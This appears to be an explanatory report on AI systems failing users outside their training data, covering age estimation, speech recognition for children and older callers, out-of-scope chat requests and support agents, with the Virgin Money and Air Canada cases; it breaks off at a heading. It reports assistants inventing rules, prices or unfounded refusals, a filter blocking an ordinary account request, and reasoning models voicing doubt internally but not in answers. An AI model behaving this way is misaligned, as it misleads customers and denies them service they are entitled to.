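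A different test gave the software an earlier photograph of the same person with the correct age attached. This reduced the error for all five algorithms listed in *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), for instance from 3.02 to 1.99 years for Idemia's and from 3.00 to 2.61 for Yoti's. The earlier photograph helps the software allow for someone who always looks old for their age. But it may also correct a bias against a whole group of similar faces, so the improvement doesn't cleanly measure how much error would remain with more training data.

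For these reasons, an error of about three years in estimating the 78-year-old woman's age would be unsurprising, even from good software. If the average error for people like her is ten or twelve years, that is a reason to ask the vendor how many older faces were in the software's training data.

### Predicting age from account behaviour

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, estimates whether a user is under 18 without needing an image of their face. According to OpenAI, the system uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If it estimates that the user is probably under 18, it switches the account to a version with tighter limits on sensitive material.

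OpenAI's automated age check has placed some adults in the teenage version of ChatGPT. OpenAI says one reason is that the system defaults to the teenage version when it isn't confident about someone's age. Some mistakes about adults are therefore an expected result of a cautious rule, much as shops that follow Challenge 25 ask a 24-year-old for identification.

The rule doesn't explain why the system was unsure about a particular adult. Behaviour is probably weaker evidence of age than a face, since a teacher preparing lessons and a pupil doing homework may ask about the same books at the same time of day. A 78-year-old who opened an account last week has little history for the system to use. The training data may also have included few adults with habits like those of the misplaced adults, but no public evidence links the errors to such a gap.

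An adult wrongly placed in the restricted version can restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie. The selfie check relies on face-based software, which is a bigger risk for a 19-year-old than for a 78-year-old.

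## Speech recognition for children and older callers

If a 78-year-old woman phones a travel insurer instead of using its website, software has to turn her speech into text before it can look up a quote. Her age affects only how she sounds and never appears as a number, so an age limit in the code can't catch a gap in the training data. The same is true of a 6-year-old who orders at a drive-through.

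### From sound to action

A telephone system usually handles speech in stages. A detector picks out the parts of the audio that contain a voice, and a timer marks the end of the caller's speech, typically after a short silence. The recogniser divides the audio into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy in each slice at different frequencies. A neural network then predicts the most probable words from these measurements and from patterns in which words tend to follow one another. Another program matches the text to a task, such as giving a quote, picks out details such as "Portugal", and carries out the task.

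This process can stop at the detector, which may not recognise an unfamiliar voice as speech. *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan* (2026) examines software that works out who is speaking when. Models trained on ordinary adult speech missed some speech from children and older adults, and further training on speech from those groups substantially reduced the misses. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) similarly reports that a recogniser trained only on adult speech left out 17.69% of the individual speech sounds children produced.

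Even when the recogniser detects the voice, it can get the words wrong. The Acoustical Society of America's *Can You Hear Me Now?* gives an imagined example in which a child says "My chest hurts" and the computer transcribes it as "My test works." The wrong version is an ordinary sentence, so nothing obvious would cause the next program to reject it.

### Pitch, pace and articulation

The vocal tract, which runs from the vocal folds to the lips, behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end. The lowest resonance of such a tube is:

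resonance = speed of sound / (4 × length)

A child's vowel can resemble a different adult vowel because the resonances of the vocal tract distinguish one vowel from another, and a shorter tract resonates at higher frequencies. With sound travelling at 350 metres per second, a 17.5 cm tract, about the length of a man's, resonates at 500 Hz, and a young child's 12.5 cm tract resonates at 700 Hz. Children also speak at a higher pitch, and *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (2025) points out that the same child's speech varies considerably over short periods. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by scaling every child's voice down by a fixed amount.

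*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes older adults' speech as quieter and slower than younger adults', sometimes with a tremor. Quiet words are easier to lose in background noise, and the system's timer is more likely to cut off slow speakers before they finish.

### Word error rate

Researchers score a recogniser by comparing its text with a careful human transcript:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words actually spoken

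In a constructed example, a drive-through customer says "a cheeseburger with no onions and a small coffee please". If the recogniser drops "no", one of the ten words, the word error rate is 10% and the customer gets onions. Dropping "please" instead gives the same error rate, but the order is correct.

A small difference in error rate can also make a large difference to how many calls succeed. Suppose a caller reads out a six-digit policy number and the recogniser gets each digit wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole number right in 74% of calls (0.95⁶). At a 15% error rate, it does so in only 38%. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests this kind of exact accuracy on 1,482 items, such as account numbers and email addresses, in recordings of 85 speakers. It compares results by type of item but not by age group.

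For Chinese, researchers usually replace the word error rate with the character error rate, which counts characters instead of words. Either rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words or characters that nobody said.

### How current systems perform by age

Tu and colleagues collected about ten hours of English speech from children and another ten from older adults, using YouTube videos, and had people transcribe the recordings. These are the word error rates for six of the 14 systems they tested on both age groups.

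| System | Children | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 18.3% | 13.5% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 20.6% | 15.3% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 23.1% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 35.9% | 36.9% |
| Meta OmniASR 3B | 45.2% | 24.2% |

GPT-4o Transcribe was the only one of the 14 systems that did better on children than on older adults. The benchmark has no matching recordings of younger adults, so it can't show how much of the error comes from age. Its accent recordings, also from YouTube, suggest that other factors matter at least as much. The lowest error rate from any system was 7.0% on Indian English but 23.7% on Scottish English, which was higher than the lowest rate for children.

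Recordings of children and adults speaking in the same room allow a better comparison. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, describes a system built around Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser. On one collection, its error rate was 12% for 1,298 adult utterances and 18% for children, including 877 utterances from 3- to 5-year-olds. On another, which families recorded at home with head-mounted cameras, the rates were 30–37% for adults and 21–111% for children. The system made more errors on the adults in those homes than on the children in the first collection, which shows how much the recording itself matters.

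Speech recognition accuracy also varies widely with a child's age. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) reports that a medium-sized version of Whisper had an error rate of 39.1% at ages 4 to 7, 13.5% at 8 to 10 and 15.2% at 11 to 15.

Error rates for children also depend on the speaking task. Two large versions of Whisper got only 9.3% and 9.4% of words wrong when children read aloud, according to *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025). But *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) found notably high error rates for single-word utterances, the kind of answer telephone menus require. These utterances give a recogniser no surrounding words to use as context.

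### Older adults compared with teenagers

In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, plus three models of their own. The recordings include about 40 hours of speech from the Netherlands and 25 from Flanders, some read aloud and some spoken to a machine. The native speakers are children, teenagers and older adults. The researchers used teenagers as the reference group because the recordings include no younger native adults, and earlier work had found similar error rates for teenagers and younger adults.

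When Dutch speakers read aloud, every system did best on teenagers, less well on older adults and worst on children. When they talked to a machine, which is closer to a phone call, nine of the 12 systems showed no significant difference between children and older adults, and nearly all did significantly worse on both groups than on teenagers. When Flemish speakers read aloud, however, most systems transcribed older adults better than teenagers, so accuracy does not always fall with age.

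The largest gap between age groups in the study was 16.1 percentage points, compared with 41.4 between native and non-native speakers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training data represent age differences well, but they infer this from the error rates, because most of the companies don't disclose what data they trained their systems on.

Speech recognition may be much less accurate for the oldest callers than for other older adults. *WildElder* (2025) tested a Chinese speech recogniser after further training on older people's speech. The character error rate was fairly stable from ages 70 to 85, rose markedly after 85, and was highest from 90 to 95. It was also about 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women, so a test made up mostly of women in their seventies would underestimate the error rate for older callers as a whole.

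Some of this speech is hard for people as well. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) compared recognisers with native listeners on speech from Dutch children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. In *Human vs AI*, a student project, Weng had people transcribe 40 clips of Dutch speakers aged 65 or over and found that people and recognisers tended to struggle with the same clips. Both results are preliminary, but they suggest that more training data wouldn't remove all of the errors. Unlike these listeners, though, a human agent on a real call can ask the caller to repeat something.

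### Adding the missing voices

If a coverage gap causes part of the error, further training (fine-tuning) on the missing voices should reduce it. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) tested this on JASMIN-CGN, the Dutch collection that Zhang and colleagues used for their age comparison, with separate fine-tuned versions of Whisper for different groups.

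| Speakers | Relative fall in word error rate |
|---|---|
| Native children | 81% |
| Non-native children | 72% |
| Non-native adults | 67% |
| Native older adults | 65% |

An 81% fall would cut a 40% error rate to 7.6%. The gains are very large, but the training and test recordings came from the same collection, so the models may have learned its microphones, tasks and typical wording as well as its speakers' voices.

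A Dutch test in a different setting gives some reason to worry about this. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) tested recognisers on older adults talking to a health chatbot. General multilingual models did better than models fine-tuned for older Dutch speakers.

Fine-tuning on new voices can also make a model less accurate for the people it already served, because it overwrites some of what the model learned from earlier recordings. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The gains in the table are for the groups whose recordings the researchers added, so they don't show whether the models lost accuracy on ordinary adult speech.

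*Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026) measured the accuracy a speech recognition model lost when adapted to new subject matter, rather than a new age group. The model started with an error rate of 12.8% on its original test recordings and 8.0% on banking speech. Fine-tuning on banking recordings and their transcripts improved accuracy on banking speech but reduced it on the original recordings. Using banking text alone, or mixing it with recordings, also improved accuracy on banking speech and limited the loss on the original recordings. A company that adds older voices to its training data should check whether accuracy falls for younger callers.

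Fine-tuning can also introduce errors that the original model didn't make. *EchoVoices* (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on Mandarin speech from people aged 75 to 85 and from children aged 3 to 5. On one of the two datasets, the smallest version's character error rate fell from 82.85% to 29.73%. However, a fine-tuned medium version had a high error rate because it left out many characters. Looking up similar stored examples during transcription reduced this problem and lowered the smallest version's error rate to 26.69%.

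### Errors with other causes

Suppose an insurer's phone system treats 0.8 seconds of silence as the end of a request. A 78-year-old woman says "I need cover for", pauses for a second to find the dates, and continues "two weeks in Portugal". The system stops listening at the pause and acts on only the first four words, which it transcribed correctly. The engineers need to lengthen the timer, because training the recogniser on more recordings of older voices would not fix this error. They may have chosen 0.8 seconds because they tested the timer only on faster speakers.

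A11y Paradise's *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* reports a month-long study of older adults using voice assistants at home, in which their errors did not become less frequent with experience. It recommends, among other things, allowing more speaking time. If practice doesn't help, a company can't expect older callers to adapt to a timer that cuts them off.

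A speaker's health can affect speech recognition more than age does. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested two versions of Whisper on 83 older adults reading commands for Amazon's Alexa assistant. Thirty had no cognitive impairment, 28 had mild impairment and 25 had dementia. Whisper made more errors on the speakers with dementia, and error rates were higher for quieter speech and unsteady voices. If a company recruited only healthy volunteers in their seventies to record training data, the data would cover that age group but still lack speech from people with dementia.

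The effects of dialect can be mistaken for effects of age. In Zhang and colleagues' test, older adults from the south of the Netherlands had the highest error rates of any older Dutch group, while regional differences among children and teenagers were small. A test that compared older southerners with teenagers from elsewhere would therefore exaggerate the effect of age.

A poor line affects callers of all ages, and even an ordinary telephone connection removes most sound above about 3,400 Hz, including much of the hiss that separates "s" from "f". A caller with hearing loss may also mishear the question and give a clear answer to a different one, an error that even a perfect recogniser couldn't fix.

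Settings can affect error rates by as much as many of the gaps between age groups. When Zhang and colleagues joined short clips into long recordings, the error rate of one Whisper version fell by 12.2 percentage points on average, even though the speakers and words were the same. Updates can also make recognition worse. Microsoft's Dutch system did worse in July 2025 than in June 2024 in 19 of 20 comparisons, so a caller could have had more trouble in 2025 even if her voice hadn't changed.

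### The Social Security telephone agent

The US Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits, so many of its callers are old or ill. Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026) reports that callers to its AI phone system have to explain aloud why they are calling before they can reach a person. The article draws on research by the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, which interviewed 52 attorneys and disability specialists. It reports that the system often misinterprets even callers who can speak and be understood.

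An agency spokesperson called the research "biased" and said services had improved, citing a smaller backlog of disability claims and more than 100 million online accounts. Neither figure measures how often the phone system misunderstands people. The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, later told Congress that the average wait on its main phone line was under five minutes in May 2026, compared with 42 minutes a year earlier. Critics quoted in The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026) doubt that service has improved that much. Even if the wait is that short, the system may still misunderstand callers.

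No public evidence shows that missing age groups in the training data caused the misinterpretations. The interviews were with people who help claimants, and their clients' difficulties could also come from speech impairments, bad lines or requests the system wasn't built to handle. Distinguishing these causes would require recordings of the failed calls, the callers' ages and correct transcripts.

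### Drive-through ordering

Restaurant chains have reported more about their systems, but very little about how well they work for customers of different ages. McDonald's tested an IBM system at more than 100 restaurants and removed it in 2024 after errors such as adding hundreds of McNuggets to an order. Tasting Table's *5 Fast Food Chains Using AI Right Now* attributes the errors to background noise and the nuances of language. McDonald's has since introduced another voice system, called Archy, according to Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI*.

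In Taco Bell's best-known failure, a customer tried to order 18,000 cups of water. This probably wasn't a recognition error, since the customer did ask for 18,000. A simple limit on quantities would have caught it. The chain kept the technology, which now takes orders at more than 900 locations, and its parent company reports a 6% rise in drive-through satisfaction. *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* (Small, 2026) also mentions a sales increase of about 1.5%. Average satisfaction could rise even if the system served a small group of customers badly.

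Burger King has been more cautious. Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus* reports that the chain is building a way for customers to choose a human instead of a bot. One of its executives said that some customers drive away because they don't want to talk to a bot, but their reluctance doesn't show that the system failed to understand anyone.

Mystery shoppers at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's found that the system finished 40% of the AI orders they observed without an employee's help, double the previous year's rate, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). This is the most useful public figure, but it doesn't show how often employees stepped in because of an unfamiliar voice.

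If a chain trains its next recogniser only on orders that the current one completed, it leaves out customers whom the system misunderstood or who drove away. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refused. The chain can reduce this gap by keeping recordings of orders that employees took over, with the customers' permission, and transcribing those first.

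## Chat assistants and requests outside their data

Typing avoids speech recognition errors, but a customer can still ask for something the assistant has no data about. Older chat assistants sort each message into one of a fixed list of tasks, so they go wrong when none fits. Assistants built on large language models can interpret almost any message, but they may lack the company rules and records needed to answer it.

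### Choosing from a fixed list of tasks

In the older design, a classifier learns from example messages for each task. Suppose the fictional travel insurer trained one on four tasks, and the 78-year-old woman asks it to send her documents in large print. The classifier gives each task a score, which softmax converts into a confidence:

| Task | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trip | 1.4 | 52% |
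| Get a quote | 0.6 | 23% |
| Make a claim | 0.2 | 16% |
| Cancel a policy | −0.4 | 9% |

The assistant picks the highest-scoring task and asks for her new travel dates. None of the listed tasks is correct, so even a better classifier would pick a wrong one. The confidences also don't show how poorly the message fits the tasks, since lowering all four scores by 5 points would leave them unchanged.

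In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained a classifier called RoBERTa on 75 of 150 tasks. It chose the correct task for 96.8% of test messages about those 75, but for none of the messages about the other 75, because it had no way to output their names.

### The CLINC150 experiment

A request that matches none of an assistant's tasks is called out of scope. Few public datasets included such requests until Larson, Mahendran and colleagues released the collection now known as CLINC150 in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). They paid people online to write short messages like those users send to an assistant. The collection has 22,500 messages covering 150 tasks, such as transferring money or asking whether old rice is safe to eat, and 1,200 out-of-scope messages, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

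The out-of-scope messages resemble the others in style and often in topic, which makes the test realistic. They were also hard to collect. When the researchers asked people for messages outside the 150 tasks, only about 69% of the responses qualified.

Larson and colleagues tried three ways of recognising these messages. The first added a 151st category, "out of scope", with its own training examples. The second rejected any message for which the classifier's confidence fell below a cutoff. The third used two classifiers, one to decide whether a message was in scope and another to choose the task. The table shows some of the best results. BERT is a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text, and Rasa is a toolkit for building assistants.

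| Classifier and method | Correct task, known tasks | Out-of-scope messages recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra category with 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, confidence cutoff | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra category with 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, extra category with 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

A company that tested BERT only on its known tasks would have measured about 97% accuracy. But when trained with 100 out-of-scope examples, the same classifier assigned about 600 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test messages to unrelated tasks. More examples helped, but even 250 can represent only a little of everything else a customer might ask. Two classifiers used together did no better, recognising at most 52.8% of out-of-scope messages.

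### Language models on the same test

Rodrigues and Vas repeated the experiment with a more recent classifier, RoBERTa, and a large language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained RoBERTa on the CLINC150 examples, including 250 out-of-scope ones. They gave Claude only the task names and the option to answer "out of scope".

| System | Correct task, known tasks | Out-of-scope messages recognised |
|---|---|---|
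| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% |

RoBERTa's result is close to BERT's in 2019, while Claude missed about a third as many out-of-scope messages. But judging from the published scores, Claude also wrongly labelled about 160 of the 4,500 ordinary test messages as out of scope, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Larson and colleagues consider that kind of mistake less serious, because the customer can rephrase the request or learn what the assistant can do, whereas a missed out-of-scope message produces a completely irrelevant reply.

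CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Claude may have encountered some of it during pretraining. The study also tested only one language model. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that language models recognised out-of-scope messages better when the list of known tasks was shorter, and argues that long lists hurt their performance more than that of smaller models. Claude's result on 150 tasks suggests that a long list need not be a serious problem, but a company with hundreds of tasks would have to test this itself.

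### How the gap moves into the documents

An assistant built on a large language model usually doesn't need a fixed list of tasks. When a message arrives, software searches the company's documents for related passages and gives them to the model with the message and instructions. The model then writes a reply. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Many assistants can also look up the customer's records.

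Pretraining on a huge amount of text covers most of the ways customers phrase things, so a chat assistant can easily understand a request for large print. But the pretraining data is unlikely to include whether a particular insurer offers large print, what it charges a 78-year-old customer, or what it agreed with her last week. If the assistant's documents and records don't contain the answer either, retraining the model on more varied messages won't close the gap.

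*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap in a bank's support agent, which answers questions about rewards for inviting friends. The researchers split 2,760 past replies by human staff into 8,680 factual claims, and an AI checker looked for support for each claim in the documents and records available to the agent. About 2,190 claims, or 25%, lacked full support, even though the team had already expanded the documents after earlier checks.

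| What was missing | Claims |
|---|---|
| Facts about the customer, such as which application a reward belongs to | about 1,130 |
| General product rules or instructions | about 580 |
| Guidance on service decisions, such as whether staff can reconsider one | about 480 |

One rule missing from the documents was that a customer's status updates within 96 hours after the customer meets the requirements. Human staff knew this and told customers, but the checker could not find the rule until an editor added it.

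The true share is probably lower than 25%. In a check of 100 examples, the AI checker found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of the gaps it reported were real. If those rates held for all the claims, about 18% lacked full support, which would still be a lot for an agent with a narrow subject and carefully maintained documents.

Some rules may not be in any document. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test in which a developer has to write the rules for a retailer's support agent from the retailer's records, includes a few rules that only a simulated operations manager knows. This is a design choice, so it doesn't measure how common unwritten rules are, but it matches the bank's experience with the 96-hour rule.

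### A question about cover at 78

In this constructed example, an insurer's policy document sets terms for only two age groups. Customers aged 18 to 49 pay the standard premium, and those aged 50 to 65 pay 20% more and fill in a medical questionnaire. A 78-year-old woman asks the assistant whether she can get two weeks' cover in Portugal and how much it would cost.

The search returns the line about ages 50 to 65 because it is the most similar to her question. The line is relevant but doesn't contain the answer. The model could reply in at least four ways.

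| Reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "You pay 20% more than the standard premium." | It applies the terms for customers of 50 to 65. |
| "Customers aged 66 to 80 pay 40% more." | No such rule exists. |
| "We don't insure anyone over 65." | The document doesn't exclude older customers. |
| "The terms I have stop at 65, so I'll pass you to a colleague." | Nothing. |

Applying the nearest rule has the same effect as clipping her age to 65 in the pricing code. The 40% surcharge is more like a network continuing its slope, since it follows the pattern of the lines above it. It would look plausible to an employee who didn't know the rates.

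Like the surcharge, the refusal has no basis in the document, though it sounds cautious and may be true. It may be the hardest of these errors to notice, because a customer who believes it will buy cover elsewhere and never make a claim or a complaint.

Invented rules are common enough that *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) lists fabricated rules, timelines and processes among the errors its evaluators look for. Companies can instruct the model not to invent them. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a widely used test of support agents, the sample instructions for a telecoms agent forbid it to provide information that did not come from the user or its tools, and require it to transfer the user to a person when it cannot handle a request. Under those instructions, only the last reply to the 78-year-old would be acceptable.

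### How often models admit that an answer is missing

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 language models on a very similar problem. The test used documents from a wiki about the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 700 questions that the documents could answer and 300 about features that the wiki covered only later. The subject is far from insurance, but a newly added game item resembles a new product that a company has not yet described in its help pages.

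One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but the documents described only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised in the game and would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B gave a made-up figure of 8 without any documents, but replied that it didn't know when it had them.

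That improvement was typical of the 40 set-ups Thakur and colleagues tested, which included some models both with and without a reasoning step before the answer. Searching the documents once made models significantly more likely to acknowledge missing knowledge in 38 of the 40. Letting a model search again when it judged the passages insufficient made it less likely to acknowledge the gap in 30 of the 40, and hardly changed accuracy on answerable questions. With repeated searches, models acknowledged the gap on an average of only 46.4% of the unanswerable questions.

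Extra searching made the assistants less safe, possibly because each search adds more passages about similar things, which make an unsupported answer look better founded. The study found a related effect when it removed the background story from each question, such as a player riding a horse towards a fence, and all ten models tested this way became more likely to say that they didn't know. A customer who describes her cruise, her grandchildren and her knee before asking about her age may therefore be more likely to get an invented answer than one who asks directly.

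Reasoning before answering does not reliably make models better at declining unanswerable questions. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), two models trained to reason step by step were on average 24% worse at this than the models they were built from. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but often fail to say so.

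These models are now old, but Thakur and colleagues found the same tendency in newer ones when they had no documents. With reasoning turned on, 8 of 13 models gave significantly fewer "I don't know" answers, and none gave more. Claims that the item didn't exist replaced most of those answers. When the models had documents, as a company's assistant normally would, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

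### Results from customer-service agents

Stoianov and colleagues also tested how well agents answered real customers. They used 500 conversations that staff had taken over after the bank's old chatbot failed to handle them. GPT-5.5 then judged each model's written answers, flagging any that made an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke one of the bank's rules for replies.

| Model | Answers flagged | Replies that addressed the customer's need |
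|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained to stay within the evidence | 8.6% | 71.5% |

Giving GPT-5.5 all the bank's documents, instead of letting it search them, lowered its rate of flagged answers only from 17.5% to 17.1%. Most of its flagged answers therefore did not come from a search that missed the right passage. In some, the model may have added information the documents lacked, but in others it misread the documents or broke a rule about replies.

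The study separates these causes for the trained model, and few of the model's errors involved invented information. The judge found outside knowledge in 0.8% of the model's answers, distorted evidence in 8.0% and rule violations in 6.3%, with some answers counted in more than one group. Adding documents wouldn't necessarily prevent the model from distorting a rule that the existing documents contain, since that error isn't a coverage gap.

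The rates also depend on the judge. Kimi K3 flagged 1.5% of the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the same answers. Professional reviewers checked 800 of the trained model's live conversations and found unsupported claims in 0.6% of answers. The live conversations were probably easier on average, since the 500 in the test were ones the old chatbot had failed to handle. Each figure is more useful for comparing two models under the same judge than for estimating how often customers are misled.

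Results also vary widely when the rules are available and only the customers are unusual. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) tested 20 models on customer-service cases based on written policies, using simulated customers with different expectations and behavior. Gemini 3.8 scored 94.2 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.8, GPT-6 Astra 82.7 and MiniMax M3 22.7. MiniMax M3 had the highest score on health consultations, so a model's score in one field is a poor guide to its score in another. The scores measure whether the model followed the policy and completed the task, not how it handled requests the policy didn't cover.

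### When the rules are silent or unclear

A policy can mention a subject and still leave a customer's case undecided. *PolicyBank* (2026) calls this a policy specification gap. In one of its examples, a customer wants to exchange a faulty product for the same model, but the rule on exchanges requires a "different product option". The rule's author was presumably thinking of customers who had changed their minds and didn't consider faulty goods.

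Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for gaps in the written policies of *τ²-Bench* and found 15 in the airline policy. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on at least one of them. For example, customers cannot change a basic economy flight, but they can upgrade the cabin, and customers in higher cabins can change their flights. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight.

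Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted each task four times. They matched the expected answer in 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and in 51% on the rest. GPT-5 had the largest difference, with 32% on the affected tasks and 65% on the rest. On one of the upgrade tasks, it matched the expected answer in two of its four runs, so two customers making the same request at a real airline could get different answers.

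Cao argues that many of these failures aren't the models' fault, because a competent employee could defend either answer. The test's maintainers seem to have had the same difficulty. In a later version, they allowed the upgrade in one task and refused it in another without changing the policy. The difference in success rates calls for some caution, though. Seven tasks are very few, and a task counted as affected only if at least one run had failed, which would lower the average for those tasks even if the policy gaps had no effect.

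The retail policy also had two gaps, but they affected no tasks because the ordering software rejected the disputed actions. The insurer could add the same protection. If its quoting software blocked quotes for anyone over 65, an assistant could still invent a surcharge in conversation, but it could not sell a policy at that price.

### Virgin Money's chatbot

In January 2025 the financial commentator David Birch published a reply from a chatbot at Virgin Money, a British bank. In *Don’t You Call Me a Virgin, Says Virgin Money’s Chatbot*, March (2025) reports that Birch had asked about ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts: "I have two ISAs with Virgin Money; how do I merge them?" The chatbot asked him not to use words like that and warned that it would not continue the chat if he did.

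The chatbot's reply reads like a fixed warning triggered by a filter for offensive language. March calls it a hallucination, the usual word for an answer invented by a language model, but Hogg's (2025) account in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* doesn't support that. A person familiar with the matter told him the chatbot was one of the bank's older models and used only basic language processing. The reply also contains no invented fact about ISAs.

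A bad filter is therefore the most likely explanation. The bank said there was "more at work than just single word exception", which could mean that the filter was a trained classifier rather than a list of banned words. If it was trained on general online chat, where "virgin" is often an insult, and on few messages from the bank's own customers, the failure would also involve a coverage gap. The bank hasn't published enough to show whether it did.

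It seems clear that the question was not unusual, since Virgin Money's customers must type the bank's name all the time and merging two accounts is an ordinary request. A filter placed in front of the chatbot would have stopped the message even if the chatbot had perfect data on ISAs. The bank apologised, told Birch that he could merge the accounts and removed the chatbot. Its newer assistant, Redi, did not repeat the error when given the same request.

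### The Air Canada ruling

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket. He bought two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

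Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. A tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's reply.

The ruling doesn't establish that an AI invented the policy, although the case is often cited as an example of this. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The conversation also took place about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, when few companies used generative models for customer service. Someone at the airline may have written the reply by hand and got the rule wrong, or the rule may have changed afterwards.

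Air Canada had a written rule for Moffatt's situation, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page that contained it. So the company's documents had no gap, and the chatbot gave an unsupported answer that contradicted them. The chatbot may have had no access to that page, which would be a gap in the documents supplied to it, but the ruling doesn't show this. The airline would have to publish where the reply came from to settle the question.

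### Whether larger models solve the problem

Larger models have mostly solved the problem of unfamiliar wording. A general language model recognised far more of CLINC150's out-of-scope messages than a classifier trained on the dataset did, and in *DeclineCraft*, larger models answered more questions correctly.

Size didn't help in the same way with missing facts. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between how often a model acknowledged missing knowledge and either its size or its release date. Kirichenko and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier with 20 models, including versions of Llama with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Thakur's sample of 27 models could still be too small to show a modest effect. The result for release date also changes if a denial that the item exists counts as an acceptable answer. For the 78-year-old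 woman, that would mean accepting "We don't insure anyone over 65" as a good reply.

Newer models are not always better at customer service. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.0, about six points higher than its successor GPT-6 Astra, although Astra did better in coding and mathematics.

A larger model also can't retrieve a price that the insurer has never set. It can only recognise that the price is missing, and training seems to affect that more than size does. At the bank, Stoianov and colleagues sharply cut Qwen3.6-27B's flagged answers without making the model larger, by rewarding claims that its evidence supported. The reward also covered the bank's rules for replies, so not all of the improvement came from fewer invented claims.

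## Measuring coverage before release

Engineers can find many coverage gaps before release, often without running the model. The simplest check is to count the training examples for each kind of customer.

### Counting customers in each group

In this constructed example, the travel insurer's training file is fuller than the one that stopped at age 65. It contains 10,000 enquiries, including 63 from people over 65. The table shows the number of enquiries in each age group by product and channel, and an asterisk marks every cell with fewer than 30.

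| Age | Single trip, web | Single trip, phone | Cruise, web | Cruise, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 4,075 | 620 | 45 | 12* |
| 41–65 | 3,900 | 1,050 | 160 | 75 |
| Over 65 | 41 | 14* | 6* | 2* |

Of the 63 older customers in the data, 41 asked about a single trip on the website and only two phoned about a cruise. If the insurer sells cruise insurance by phone, its model has almost no examples of the older people who will call. A count by age alone would miss this gap, because 63 customers might seem enough to learn something from.

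### Uncovered patterns

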